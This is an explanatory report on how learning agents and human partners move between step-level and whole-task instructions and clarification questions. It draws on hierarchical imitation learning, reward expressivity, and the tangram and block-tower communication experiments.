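# How cooperative agents learn to ask and answer clarification questions at different levels of abstraction

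## What does it mean to ask at a higher or lower level of abstraction?

A clarification question asks for missing information about what a partner means or wants, or about how to do it. People ask such questions when they work together, and since about 2000 researchers have tried to build dialogue systems, robots and other learning programs that can ask them too. Testoni and Fernández explain in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) that these questions usually arise when an instruction is too ambiguous or incomplete for the recipient to continue with enough confidence. A program that learns a task from a partner must also decide how much of the task one question should cover, such as a single small movement or a whole plan. This choice affects how fast the program learns and how much work the partner must do to answer. Most experiments on this choice use small simulated worlds,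 where a second program stands in for the human teacher.

### One task, five questions

In *Progressively Efficient Learning*, Zheng, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained a program to bake pork in a two-dimensional world that imitates the video game Minecraft. The player walks around a ten-by-ten grid, gathering materials and combining them into new things. Baking pork takes 68 actions on average. The simulator comes from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies* (Sohn, Oh and Lee, 2018). Its player has ten actions: a step up, down, left or right, a pickup, and five "use" actions whose result depends on where the player stands. To get stone, the player walks to a stone and picks it up. To make a stone pickaxe, a player who has a stone and a stick walks to a work space and takes the first "use" action. Each of these errands takes one action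 per cell of distance, counted along rows and columns, plus one for the pickup or the crafting, so getting a stone three cells away takes four actions.

Baking does not appear among the 26 subtasks of the original simulator, which stops at getting the pork. Zheng and colleagues put it at the top of a tree of smaller tasks, part of which looks like this:

```
bake pork
├── get coal
│   └── make stone pickaxe
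│       └── get stone
│           └── left, up, up, pick up
└── hit pig
```

The full tree has more branches. For instance, the pickaxe also needs a stick. The pickaxe is presumably under the coal because the player needs it to mine coal. In the simulator, some materials can be collected only with the right tool.

Suppose a learner in this world is holding nothing. Its partner has asked for baked pork, and the learner is unsure what to do first. It can ask about this in at least five ways.

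| Question | What a "yes" settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Do I step left?" | The next action, from this cell | Every later action, and the reason for going left |
| "Do I get stone first?" | All the steps up to the pickup | What the stone is for |
| "Do I make the stone pickaxe first?" | The stone, the stick and the trip to the work space | What the pickaxe is for |
| "Do I get coal first?" | The whole first branch of the tree | The pig and the baking |
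| "Shall I go ahead and bake the pork?" | The entire task | Nothing, if the learner can already do it |

A partner who knows the task could answer yes to all five questions (provided that left is the right way to go). The answers differ in how much behaviour they cover, and those that cover more depend on the condition in the last row. A learner that has never made a pickaxe and is told to make one knows what to do next but not how to start. It can act on the answer to the question about stone, or even the one about the single step. A learner that can already make pickaxes easily would waste its partner's time by asking either question.

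A bare "no" is less useful when the question is more abstract. Answering "no" to "Do I get coal first?" rules out a whole branch without indicating which branch to take instead. The simulated teachers of Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by always replying with a correct proposal. If a learner says it will get iron, a teacher may answer "get coal", "make stone pickaxe" or "get stone", since each correctly describes how to begin.

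### The terms

The learner is the agent that does not know the task or what its partner wants, and can ask. The teacher is the human or program that answers, confirms, corrects or scores. The state is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next. Zheng and colleagues encode it as 19 layers of the ten-by-ten grid, which record the positions of the player, the other objects and the terrain. A primitive action is the smallest move the environment allows, such as one step on the grid.

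A policy is the learner's rule for choosing what to do next. In the simplest case, it gives a probability to each primitive action *a* in each state *s*, written π(*a* | *s*). An intention is a symbol or phrase, such as "get coal", that refers to a sequence of actions meant to accomplish a task. Once a learner has intentions, its choice depends on the current intention as well as the state, because a step left from the same cell may be right for fetching stone but wrong for reaching the pig. Zheng and colleagues therefore write the policy as π(*u* | *s*, *i*), where *i* is the current intention and *u* is what the learner does next. The learner may name a further intention, declare the current one finished, or stop talking and carry it out.

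The level of abstraction of an expression is the amount of behaviour it covers. Zheng and colleagues measure it by the number of primitive actions that the best possible player would need for the task. By this measure, the level of "get stone" depends on the map, since it may take four actions on one map and twelve on another. To chart how a learner's proposals change over time, the same paper instead sorts intentions by their distance from the root of the tree. The two measures can rank tasks differently. For example, "hit pig" is directly under "bake pork", at the same depth as "get coal", but with a pig close by it may take fewer actions than the pickaxe task one step further down. The action count is the better guide to how much talk an expression saves, and the rest of this report uses it unless another measure is named.

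Instructions, like questions, have levels of abstraction. In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021) had 22 people play a robot that tidies unfamiliar tools in a virtual spacecraft. An experimenter, acting as "commander", gave them instructions and answered their questions by text chat. One high-level instruction said that the "tesla capacitor" belonged on a certain shelf of the secondary cabinet. The low-level version gave four commands: move to the primary cabinet, pick up the capacitor, move to the secondary cabinet, place it on the shelf. Ten of the participants received both kinds of instruction. Trials lasted about 1,063 seconds on average with high-level instructions and about 748 with low-level ones. People did not ask significantly more questions in the high-level trials. Questions made up a larger share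 of what they said, 74 per cent against 58, but part of that gap is an artefact, because participants tended to acknowledge each low-level command and every acknowledgement counted as a statement.

### Open questions, alternatives and confirmations

Questions also differ in form, which determines what the teacher has to supply. An open question ("How do I get the coal?") leaves the answer to the teacher. A choice between alternatives ("Coal first, or the pig?") lists the possible answers. In a confirmation ("I'll get the coal first, yes?"), the learner proposes one interpretation and the teacher accepts or corrects it. Any of these forms can occur at any level. For example, "Which way now?" is an open question about one step, and "You want pork?" is a confirmation of the whole task.

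In the spacecraft study, half of all utterances were open questions, 15 per cent were yes/no questions, 3 per cent offered alternatives, and the rest were statements. Gervits and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of people learning a task, in which 81 per cent of the questions were yes/no questions. They attribute the difference to the domain and to how familiar the task was. That seems right, because people need a guess before they can ask someone to confirm it, and the spacecraft tools had invented names that gave no clues about them.

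Benotti and Blackburn (2021) make a similar point in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*. They argue that people prefer to ask when they have a good hypothesis to offer, and that a longer shared history makes good hypotheses easier to find. They study the SCARE corpus, fifteen long conversations in which one person guides another through a virtual game world. In one, the follower has to put an object into a cabinet and asks "so how do I open it?" Before the guide replies, the follower adds "one of the buttons?", which turns the open question into a request for confirmation within a few seconds. The guide says yes and specifies the left button.

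Benotti and Blackburn cite corpus studies in which people most often phrased their clarification requests as declarative sentences, like "So you want me to go above the carpenter", so grammar alone doesn't reliably identify these requests. The learner in the pork experiment also uses declarative sentences and never asks an open question. It announces only the first part of its plan ("to bake pork, I will get coal") and leaves the pig for later, so that the teacher has less to correct at once.

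### Not knowing what, and not knowing how

A learner may ask the same question either because it does not know what its partner wants or because it knows the goal but not how to achieve it. Sohn and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a meal within the hour. Several combinations of dishes would do, and they differ in how long they take and how much the owner would enjoy them. The robot needs the owner to tell it their tastes, but it could discover for itself that bread needs slicing before it goes into the toaster. Trial and error is therefore an alternative to asking when a learner lacks know-how, but mostly not when it lacks knowledge of its partner's wishes.

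Sohn and colleagues draw the line between "what to do" and "how to do it" differently. For them, the "what" is the choice of subtask and the "how" is the sequence of moves that completes it. This division is useful for building a program, but it shifts with one's position in the tree of subtasks. Making a pickaxe is part of the "how" of getting coal, but it is also a "what" whose own "how" includes fetching stone. For clarification, not knowing what is wanted means not knowing the partner's purpose, whether the behaviour in question is a whole task or a small step.

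The pork experiment tests the second gap almost exclusively. The learner is given the name of its main task at the start of each episode, so it has to work out what the task involves but not what the teacher wants. The results are therefore good evidence about learners that lack skill, but they offer little about assistants that have misjudged what a person wants.

The two gaps are harder to separate in human behaviour. Twelve of the participants in the spacecraft study received instructions only if they asked for them, and had to work out for themselves which tools and places mattered. Questions about goals made up 17.8 per cent of their questions, compared with 8.5 per cent among the ten whom the commander told what to do. Requests to confirm an action were also more common, at 9.8 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent. People who were unsure of the purpose therefore also checked more of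 their individual actions. With so few participants, though, the exact proportions deserve little weight.

### The other meaning of "level"

Linguists who study clarification use "levels" differently, to mean the stages of understanding at which a conversation can break down. In the best-known scheme, the psychologist Herbert Clark described communication as a ladder of four actions that the listener performs together with the speaker. Benotti and Blackburn give a sample question for trouble at each level. The listener has to attend to the speaker ("Are you talking to me?"), perceive the words ("What did you say?"), recognise what the speaker means by them ("The red or the blue jacket?") and take up the joint project that the speaker proposes ("Do I take the stairs up or down?").

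Nobody can complete a higher level without completing the ones below it, so evidence that someone has completed one level is also evidence that they completed the lower ones. If Anna tells Barny to sit down and he sits, she can infer that he heard and understood her. If he merely repeats her words, she knows only that he heard them. Benotti and Blackburn derive a test from this. A remark is a clarification at a given level if it would sound odd after proof of understanding at that level. For example, "OK, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" sounds odd as a clarification of the instruction just carried out, and a listener would take it as a question about the next move.

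Others have divided Clark's levels more finely. Schlangen (2004), in *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue*, classified the kinds of non-understanding that lead people to ask for clarification, to make Clark's model more precise. A related scheme by Rodríguez and Schlangen, which the lecture slides *More on Grounding* (2014) reproduce, separates an unknown word ("What's a double torx?") from an unclear reference ("Which square?"), both of which belong to Clark's third level.

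A question can be high on one scale and low on the other. "Do I take the stairs up or down?" is at the top of Clark's ladder but near the bottom of a task tree, since it concerns one small movement. "Did you say bake pork?" is low on the ladder because it is about hearing, but high on the tree because it concerns the entire task. Most of what the pork learner might ask belongs on Clark's top rung, because the learner receives each intention as a code for one item in a list of known tasks and so cannot mishear or encounter an unfamiliar word. The task tree subdivides this one rung, which most research on clarification had passed over in favour of perception and understanding, according to *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake*.

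The share of clarification requests made at the top level depends heavily on the activity. In the four collections of dialogue that Benotti and Blackburn compare, it was 2 per cent in general talk such as meetings, 12 per cent in travel bookings by telephone, 22 per cent when one person told another how to build a model plane, and over half in the SCARE game. Followers in that game depended on their guide for all knowledge of the task and lost money for pressing wrong buttons. Different teams annotated the four collections, so the comparison is loose, but the increase is large. From here on, "level" without a qualifier means level in the task hierarchy.

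### Learning from corrections and learning from scores

Two standard methods for training an agent fix the exchange's level of abstraction in advance. In imitation learning, the learner attempts the task, the teacher replies with the actions it should have taken, and the learner adjusts its policy towards them. This repeats until the teacher has nothing left to correct. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a conversation in which the learner's attempt expresses its interpretation of the task. The conversation is long, since a teacher who comments on every move of an average attempt at baking pork has to make 68 comments, each at the level of "left, not up".

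In reinforcement learning, the teacher or the world supplies a score. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ γ^*t* *r*_*t*], where *r*_*t* is the reward at step *t* and γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. In the simulator of Sohn and colleagues, the player earns a reward for carrying out a subtask whose preconditions it has met, and nothing for any other action. A score takes the teacher much less effort than a list of corrections, but it gives the learner much less information. A learner that scores zero after 68 moves cannot tell from the score which move was the mistake, or what would have been better.

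Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, object that both methods rigidly constrain the format of the information that human and agent exchange. A person explaining the pork task to someone can say "bake pork", or "get coal, then hit the pig", or dictate every step, depending on what the listener already knows. With imitation learning, the person can only demonstrate the moves.

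## Why is a fixed shared language not enough?

Zheng and colleagues attribute this restriction to the static language that learner and teacher share, in which signals and their meanings stay fixed while the learner improves. The language is static whether the teacher replies with moves or with scores. *Progressively Efficient Communication*, a workshop version of the paper, calls both methods "fixed, low-level communication protocols" and says they make complex tasks slow to teach.

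### Three missing properties

Human language has three properties that Zheng and colleagues find missing from these exchanges: referentiality, productivity and pragmatism.

Referentiality is the ability to refer to things that are abstract or absent. For example, "bake pork" refers to a task that looks different on every map and that the player may not start for some time. A step to the left doesn't refer to anything else, and a score evaluates a whole attempt without referring to any part of it.

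Productivity is the ability to make new terms from old ones. In the paper's example, an expert programmer, Alice, teaches a novice, Bob. At first she has to show him how to write each program step by step. Once he knows what a for-loop is and has a function that checks whether a number is prime, she can tell him to count the two-digit primes by running the function inside a loop. She could then name that program and use the name in the next lesson. The player in the grid world, by contrast, has the same ten actions throughout training.

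Pragmatism is the choice of wording to suit a purpose. The main purpose here is to save effort for both partners, which the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs described in 1986 as the principle of least collaborative effort. Alice would dictate a program to a beginner but only name it to a colleague, and she can choose between these because she has several ways to express the same thing. A teacher who can only correct single moves doesn't have that choice.

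### Is the loss in effort or in meaning?

One objection is that a fixed set of primitives can already describe every task. Any successful attempt at baking pork is a list of moves that a patient teacher could dictate. In the building game in *PACE* (Thomas, Silvi et al., 2024), a vocabulary of two words, one for each kind of block, is enough to describe every scene, and the descriptions are about ten words long on average. On this view, a richer language saves effort but doesn't let the teacher express anything new.

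That is true of a single run on a single map, but a list of 68 moves is useless once the pig starts somewhere else, whereas "hit pig" still applies. A learner that hears only about moves has to infer the general rule from many corrected runs, which takes many labels. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a learner that retrieves objects from clutter succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time after 26,373 labels from runs that the teacher controlled. With further labels on the learner's own attempts, success rose to 87.1 per cent at 57,125 labels and 90.7 per cent at 111,555. When all 111,555 labels came from the teacher's runs, success reached only 78.8 per cent, so it is worth correcting a learner in the situations it gets into. However, the last 54,000 or so labels added less than four percentage points.

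Few people would supply that many corrections. The standard procedure for collecting them is DAgger, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. According to a survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the expert in DAgger was usually another algorithm, because the expert had to relabel every sample. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a later method, ThriftyDAgger, that requests help only in unfamiliar or risky states. It treats a state as unfamiliar when several versions of the policy disagree about what to do there, and as risky when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The expert helps less often, but still with one move at a time.

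The objection is weaker for scores, because some tasks have no accurate translation into rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study rewards that depend on the current situation and action but not on earlier events. Suppose a learner chooses between options A and B in each of two states, and its teacher is equally happy with any combination except B in both states. For the three acceptable combinations to score equally well, A and B must be worth the same in each state, but then choosing B in both states scores just as well. The teacher can avoid this by making B worth slightly less in both states, if the acceptable combinations need not score the same. Abel and colleagues prove that even when the teacher ranks behaviours, or whole sequences of moves, from better to worse, no such reward can express some tasks.

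Even when a score can express the task, it may give the learner no information about how to improve. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with GRPO, a common method for training language models. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group average. If every attempt scores zero, no score differs from the average, and the model learns nothing. The paper reports that this happened 83 per cent of the time with a small language model on basic programming problems.

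Written comments contain more information than a score and take less work than a full demonstration. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained language models with critiques from an automated judge. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns taught the models to revise an answer after a critique but barely improved their first attempts. They therefore trained the models to produce the revised answer without seeing the critique, or to predict the critique. Both methods did better than training on scores alone in reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding language feedback made learning about 2.2 times as sample-efficient. Zheng and colleagues' complaint about scores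 therefore still applies to training language models, even though these models can converse at any level of abstraction.

### Counting the labels in a 68-action task

How much effort a richer language saves depends on what the learner can already do. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) offers a simple measure of a teacher's effort. Labelling a stretch of behaviour takes one unit of effort for each choice in it, because the teacher has to supply the right choice every time. Checking whether a stretch achieved its aim takes one unit in total, because the teacher only has to look at how it ended.

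The pork task has 68 actions, which we can treat, for simplicity, as four subtasks of 17 actions each. The learner makes an attempt of the usual length, and the teacher checks the result. If it failed, the teacher may name the correct subtasks, check them in order and label the actions of the first one that went wrong.

| Situation | Action labels | Subtask labels | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
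| The teacher corrects every action | 68 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| The teacher names every subtask and also corrects every action | 68 | 4 | 1 | 73 |
| The learner has mastered all but the last subtask | 17 | 4 | 5 | 26 |
| The learner has mastered all four but chooses the wrong third one | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| The learner completes the whole task | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the task into subtasks reduces the teacher's work only once the learner has mastered a subtask, because the teacher can then replace 17 corrections with a name and a check. If the teacher still corrects every move, the subtasks add four labels to that work.

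### A teacher who corrects moves only where a subtask fails

Le and colleagues' learner has two layers. A high-level policy picks a subgoal (their term for a subtask) based on the state. Each subgoal has its own low-level policy, which chooses primitive actions until a stopping rule ends the attempt. For example, an agent that has to leave a building might choose "go to the elevator", then "take the elevator down", then "walk out", while the low-level policies control each step and button press.

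Training begins with demonstrations by the teacher, divided into subgoals. After that, each round proceeds as follows:

1. The learner attempts the whole task.
2. The teacher checks the outcome. If the learner succeeded, the round needs no labels.
3. If it failed, the teacher names the right subgoal at each point where the learner chose one.
4. The teacher goes through the attempt from the start. As long as the learner chose the right subgoal, the teacher checks whether it accomplished it, and labels the individual actions at the first failure.
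5. The learner retrains both layers on the new labels.

The teacher stops at the first failure or wrong choice because the learner is then somewhere a competent player would not have gone, and practice at hitting pigs from there is of little use.

Le and colleagues also calculate how much this can save. They assume that the learner starts with a finite list of candidate policies that includes the teacher's own. It acts by majority vote among the candidates and strikes out all those that voted for a mistake. Every mistake therefore removes at least half the list, so a learner with 1,024 candidates can make at most ten mistakes. Multiplying the maximum number of mistakes by the cost of correcting one gives a ceiling on the teacher's total effort. Leaving aside the routine check of every attempt, the ratio of the ceiling with subgoals to the ceiling without them is at most

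(*L*_high + *H*_high × *I*_low + *L*_low) / *L*_full

*L*_high is the effort of labelling the subgoals in one attempt, and *H*_high is the number of subgoals. *I*_low is the effort of checking one subgoal, *L*_low is the effort of labelling the actions within one subgoal, and *L*_full is the effort of labelling every action. For the pork example, this gives (4 + 4 × 1 + 17) / 68, or about 0.37.

The paper highlights the case in which the number of subgoals equals the number of actions in each. The cost then falls by a factor proportional to the square root of the task's length. For 68 actions the square root is about eight, but the formula contains three terms of similar size, so the reduction is a little under threefold. The reduction grows with task length and would be about 33-fold at 10,000 actions.

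These figures compare two upper bounds, and the actual labeling effort may be well below either. In particular, a teacher who labels an entire attempt may correct mistakes in several subtasks at once, which the bound for ordinary imitation doesn't account for. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula that the method reduces labeling effort.

In the main experiment, the learner had to cross mazes of 16 rooms without stepping into lava. It had four primitive actions and five subgoals: go to the room to the north, south, east or west, or go to the target. A route took about ten to twelve subgoals of roughly five steps each. Le and colleagues generated 2,000 mazes and kept half of them for testing. The teacher was a program that had computed the best route. The learner with selective corrections approached a 100 per cent success rate in fewer than 1,000 episodes and needed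 only a fraction of the action labels that ordinary DAgger used. It received most of these labels early. Once the learner could move between rooms reliably, the teacher mostly supplied subgoals, so the exchange moved up one level of abstraction.

Le and colleagues also tried a version in which the teacher names subgoals but never corrects actions, so the learner has to find the moves by trial and error. In the mazes, this version needed more subgoal labels than the one with action corrections, because the low-level policies improved more slowly and the learner kept failing. But it did much better than a learner that had to find both the subgoals and moves by trial and error. That learner never earned a reward in the full task, and it reached only about 30 per cent success when it started halfway along the best route.

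They then applied this version to the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player needs more than 200 actions to fetch a key and open a door. The four subgoals were to reach the bottom of a stair, get the key, return to the stair and open the door. In 100 runs, the learner mastered the first three subgoals 81 times, but in almost half the runs it failed to learn the fourth within the limit of four million frames. The comparison learner, which had no teacher, never mastered getting the key. A person had to give the sequence of subgoals only once, and simple detectors then checked the screen for each one. That person did not need to be able to play the game, which is an advantage over a language of single moves.

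### Why two levels are still too few

Le and colleagues attribute the trouble with the door to the length of the fourth subgoal, and suggest adding intermediate subgoals. These would probably help, but a designer would have to add them. A struggling learner cannot ask for a smaller step, because there is nothing between "open the door" and a single press of the joystick.

A similar problem arises at the most abstract level. A learner that can reach any neighbouring room still needs a separate subgoal for every room on its route. If it fails, the teacher has to label ten or twelve choices, even if the learner has crossed part of the route many times, because the language has no name for that part. Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier hierarchical methods for the same reason and add that learners in those methods have no incentive of their own to communicate more briefly. In the Minecraft-like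 world, a hierarchical imitation learner never used the most abstract intentions, even after two million requests for feedback. *ASkDAgger* (2025) has a robot ask about whole skills, which reduces the number of demonstrations that need annotation, but leaves combining these queries with low-level corrections to future work.

Evidence from a real robot arm also favours using several levels of abstraction. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained the arm to follow commands for whole tasks ("put the carrot in the pot"), subtasks ("reach for the carrot"), simple motions ("move left"), and points or paths in the camera image. A human operator who could use any kind of command completed nearly every task. When the operator could use only one kind, the best kind depended on the task. Pointing worked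 best for objects that the robot did not know by name, and motions worked best for spatial relations. Task and subtask commands were never the best kind, although they were reliable for the familiar parts of a task.

Chen and colleagues then let a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, give the commands. When they restricted it to subtasks, it sometimes recognised that the arm had mistaken a mushroom for the hammer it was supposed to fetch, but it could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the arm made the same mistake again. With the full range of commands, it could tell the arm to move up and to the right. More abstract language is therefore not always better, and a useful vocabulary has to let the speaker switch to more specific commands as well as more abstract ones.

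However, the robot's vocabulary does not grow after training, so these results support having many levels more than inventing new terms. The same caution applies to the pork experiment, because the learner starts with a list of named intentions that its designers could take from the game's wiki, although the teacher can add to the list. A fixed language that already has words at every level would avoid much of the criticism. It would fail only when partners repeatedly need a unit that nobody named in advance.

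### The case for a fixed language

A fixed language lets any partner who knows it join in. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), one model described an image so that another could pick it out of ten. GPT-4o agents told to invent a concise language for flags reached 89 per cent accuracy with descriptions about ten characters long, compared with 79 per cent in ordinary English. But a receiver that took the messages for ordinary English scored about 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags, and 30 to 40 lower on pictures of geometric objects, than one that knew about the new language. Outsiders can have the same trouble understanding shorthand that human pairs invent.

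Fixed languages are also easier to audit, since an observer needs only one dictionary to read everything that the partners have exchanged.

A fixed language also spares the partners a period of misunderstanding. In the simulations of Thomas and colleagues, the builder became less accurate each time its partner introduced a new term, though it usually recovered with practice. When the partner always chose the shortest description available, the drops in accuracy were severe, and after enough new terms accuracy stopped recovering.

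The severity of this problem depends on what a partner does with a term it doesn't know. Suppose a teacher replaces a list of 17 moves with a single name, and the partner asks what the name means. The teacher then dictates the list, so the exchange takes 19 messages instead of 17. Even if the partner has to ask three times before remembering the name, that adds only six messages in total, and the first successful use saves 16. But a partner that guesses wrongly and acts on the guess could ruin the whole task. The receivers in the image game had to choose based on a single message and could not ask questions.

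## How do people move from single steps to whole tasks when they work together?

Human partners also risk a misunderstanding when one replaces a long description with a short one. They can limit the harm because the listener can object, guess or ask before acting. Since the 1960s, psychologists have had pairs of people repeat the same task several times and tracked how their language changes. These experiments provide good evidence that instructions become shorter and more abstract, but much less evidence about questions.

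### Why two people shorten their descriptions

Older theories of reference held that a speaker works alone to find the shortest phrase that picks out the right object. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, objected that a listener in a conversation can interrupt, ask for more or suggest a better phrase, so the speaker's words are only part of the work. Their principle of least collaborative effort is that partners try to save work over the whole exchange, from the first description until they both accept that the listener has understood.

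The principle explains why speakers often begin with a phrase they know is inadequate. They may be short of time, the full description may be too complex to take in at once, or they may not know what the listener will accept. Trying a phrase and letting the listener help fix it can then take less work overall. Similarly, a confused listener could say "What?", but the speaker would have to guess what went wrong. A more specific question, such as "Putting a shoe on?", takes the listener a little more effort but saves the speaker a lot.

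Krauss and Weinheimer found in 1964 that people who refer to the same figure repeatedly tend to shorten their phrases, but only if the listener can speak in return. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used a version of their task with eight pairs of Stanford students. The two students in each pair sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 figures made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, in about 25 minutes. The pairs made errors on only 2 per cent of the figures.

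One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round he called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

Descriptions also became shorter within each round, as expected with fewer figures left to tell apart. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position, but by the sixth round the decline was only 0.4 words. The pairs had settled on names that worked regardless of which other figures were left. Such a name is a convention, a way of referring to something that partners establish through use.

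The names also tended to describe whole figures. Directors could list a figure's parts (a diamond on top of a square, say) or compare the whole to something familiar. In the first round, they did both for 42 per cent of the figures, usually giving the comparison first. By the last round, 77 per cent of their references used only the comparison. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that using the comparison alone takes less joint effort because agreeing on how to see the whole also settles how to see its parts, but not the reverse.

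However, the level of abstraction, measured by the number of primitive actions, did not change. The matcher still placed one card whether the director used 41 words or 8. To see people move up a task hierarchy, we need a task in which one name can replace instructions for several actions.

### From blocks to towers

In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) paired people online as architect and builder. The architect saw a picture of two block towers side by side and typed instructions for the builder, who could not see the picture and placed blocks on an empty grid. Each tower had four domino-shaped blocks, two upright and two flat, so a scene took eight placements. The experiment used only three different towers, and each of the three possible pairs appeared once in each of four rounds. This made twelve trials, and each tower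 appeared in eight of them.

The architect could send up to 100 characters at a time and saw each block as the builder placed it. The builder could neither write back nor move a block after placing it. After each trial, both partners saw how the result differed from the target.

The analysis covers 49 pairs. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same pairs, so its agreement with the earlier paper is not a replication. The later paper adds that the researchers recruited 73 pairs and excluded 24 because their towers were too inaccurate or because a participant reported being confused or not fluent in English. The results therefore describe pairs that coped with the task, and may overstate how well people can communicate about it.

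These pairs were accurate from the start. The researchers scored each scene from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and surplus blocks. The average score rose from 0.88 in the first round, equivalent to roughly one misplaced block, to 0.98 in the last. McCarthy and colleagues estimate that the architects used about eleven fewer words per trial with each further round, while Maeda and colleagues estimate about eight and a half fewer. The number of messages per trial also fell by about two between the first round and the last.

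To check whether architects were saving words just by leaving out ones like "the" and "please", McCarthy and colleagues had two people mark the phrases that referred to parts of the scene, without knowing who had written them or when. In these phrases, "block" and "horizontal" became less common over time, and "shape" and "C" became more common. An architect who at first wrote "two blocks placed horizontally side by side" might later write "upside down U".

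Maeda and colleagues counted how often architects referred to single blocks and to whole towers. Block references fell from an average of 7.3 per trial to 3.6, and tower references rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Each scene had two towers, so the architects were still far from naming every tower in the last round.

These averages also suggest that many early names accompanied a list of blocks, while later names replaced it. In the last round, architects named an average of 1.1 towers, which left 0.9 of a tower, or 3.6 blocks, to describe. This matches the number of block references, as if each name had replaced four of them. In the first round, naming 0.6 towers should have left 5.6 blocks, but architects made 7.3 block references. One first-round message, for instance, ended a series of placements with "to form a long looking C". Adding the name takes a few extra words, but the builder learns what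 it means by having just built the thing. Many different strategies could produce the same averages over 49 pairs, though, so this is only a plausible reading.

Architects did not develop names for whole scenes. A scene name would have covered eight placements but been useful in at most four trials, and the towers sometimes swapped sides. A tower name covered four placements and was useful in eight trials. Names for parts of towers were also rare, even though two of the towers had the same pair of blocks at the lower left. McCarthy and colleagues could not tell whether architects missed these parts or noticed them but chose not to name them. People seem to favour names for units that recur often and are large enough to save some effort. The researchers also tried to reproduce this preference in a computational model.

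### Different pairs, different words

Different pairs settled on different words. McCarthy and colleagues compared each pair's word frequencies with those of every other pair, on a scale where zero means two pairs use the same words equally often. The average difference rose by 0.08 between the first and last rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.12). A builder who switched architects halfway through might therefore have had some trouble understanding the new architect's shorthand.

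I would be cautious about the size of this change, because architects wrote much less in the last round, and small samples of text tend to differ more from one another than large ones. Architects had also stopped using words like "block" and "horizontal", which almost everyone had used at first. Both effects could increase the measured difference even if the pairs invented few terms of their own.

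Another limitation is that every pair saw the same three towers repeatedly. Without a comparison group that saw new towers each time, it is hard to separate the effect of a shared history from that of general practice. Some of the towers also looked like letters, so an architect might call a tower "C" the first time they see it. The 30-second countdown on each turn may also have encouraged brevity, although there was no penalty for exceeding it.

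The experiment complicates Krauss and Weinheimer's finding that people shorten their phrases only when the listener can speak. These builders were silent, yet their architects wrote less and less, probably because the architects could watch the blocks. A builder who puts up a C-shaped tower after reading "C" shows, without speaking, that they understood the name.

### Towers in speech and gesture

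Maeda and colleagues then ran a new laboratory experiment with 20 pairs of people. The architect and builder sat in separate rooms and wore augmented-reality headsets, which add virtual objects to the wearer's view of the room. The architect saw a virtual tower and recorded a message of up to two minutes, using speech and hand movements. The builder replayed the message, hearing the architect's voice and seeing virtual hands move over the builder's own table, and built the tower from real Lego bricks. A camera sent the architect a photograph of the result, and the architect could reply with corrections or further steps.

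The study again used three towers and twelve trials. Each tower had three bricks and appeared once in each of four rounds, always in a new combination of position and orientation. One tower was shaped like a C and another like an L. The researchers chose the third, which they called "tree", because it was more complex and had no obvious name. Each trial used only one tower because nobody in the online study had named whole scenes.

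In the first round, 74 per cent of the messages led to a correct tower. In the last round, 98 per cent did, with one failed trial. With each round, messages became about 13 seconds shorter and contained about 25 fewer words, and builders finished about 20 seconds sooner. The share of message time that architects spent on instructions about whole towers rose from 12 to 27 per cent.

Where the names appear in the messages supports the interpretation of the online data given above. In the first round, architects usually described the bricks one by one and introduced a word for the whole tower near the end. In later rounds, they used that word early on. Most architects had already used at least one tower word in the first round, so going through the steps once was often enough for them to introduce a name.

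Some builders came to treat the tower as a single unit in their actions as well as in speech. In the first round, 19 of the 20 builders placed the bricks on the grid one at a time. In the last round, 11 of them put the whole tower together first and then set it down.

The tree was harder to talk about. Instructions for it took about 26 more words than those for the C, while those for the L took about 23 fewer. This gap narrowed over the rounds as architects found names for the tree, most often "T" or "cross". They said "tree" only four times. So people can develop a short name even when the shape does not immediately suggest one, although "T" is also a letter, like C and L.

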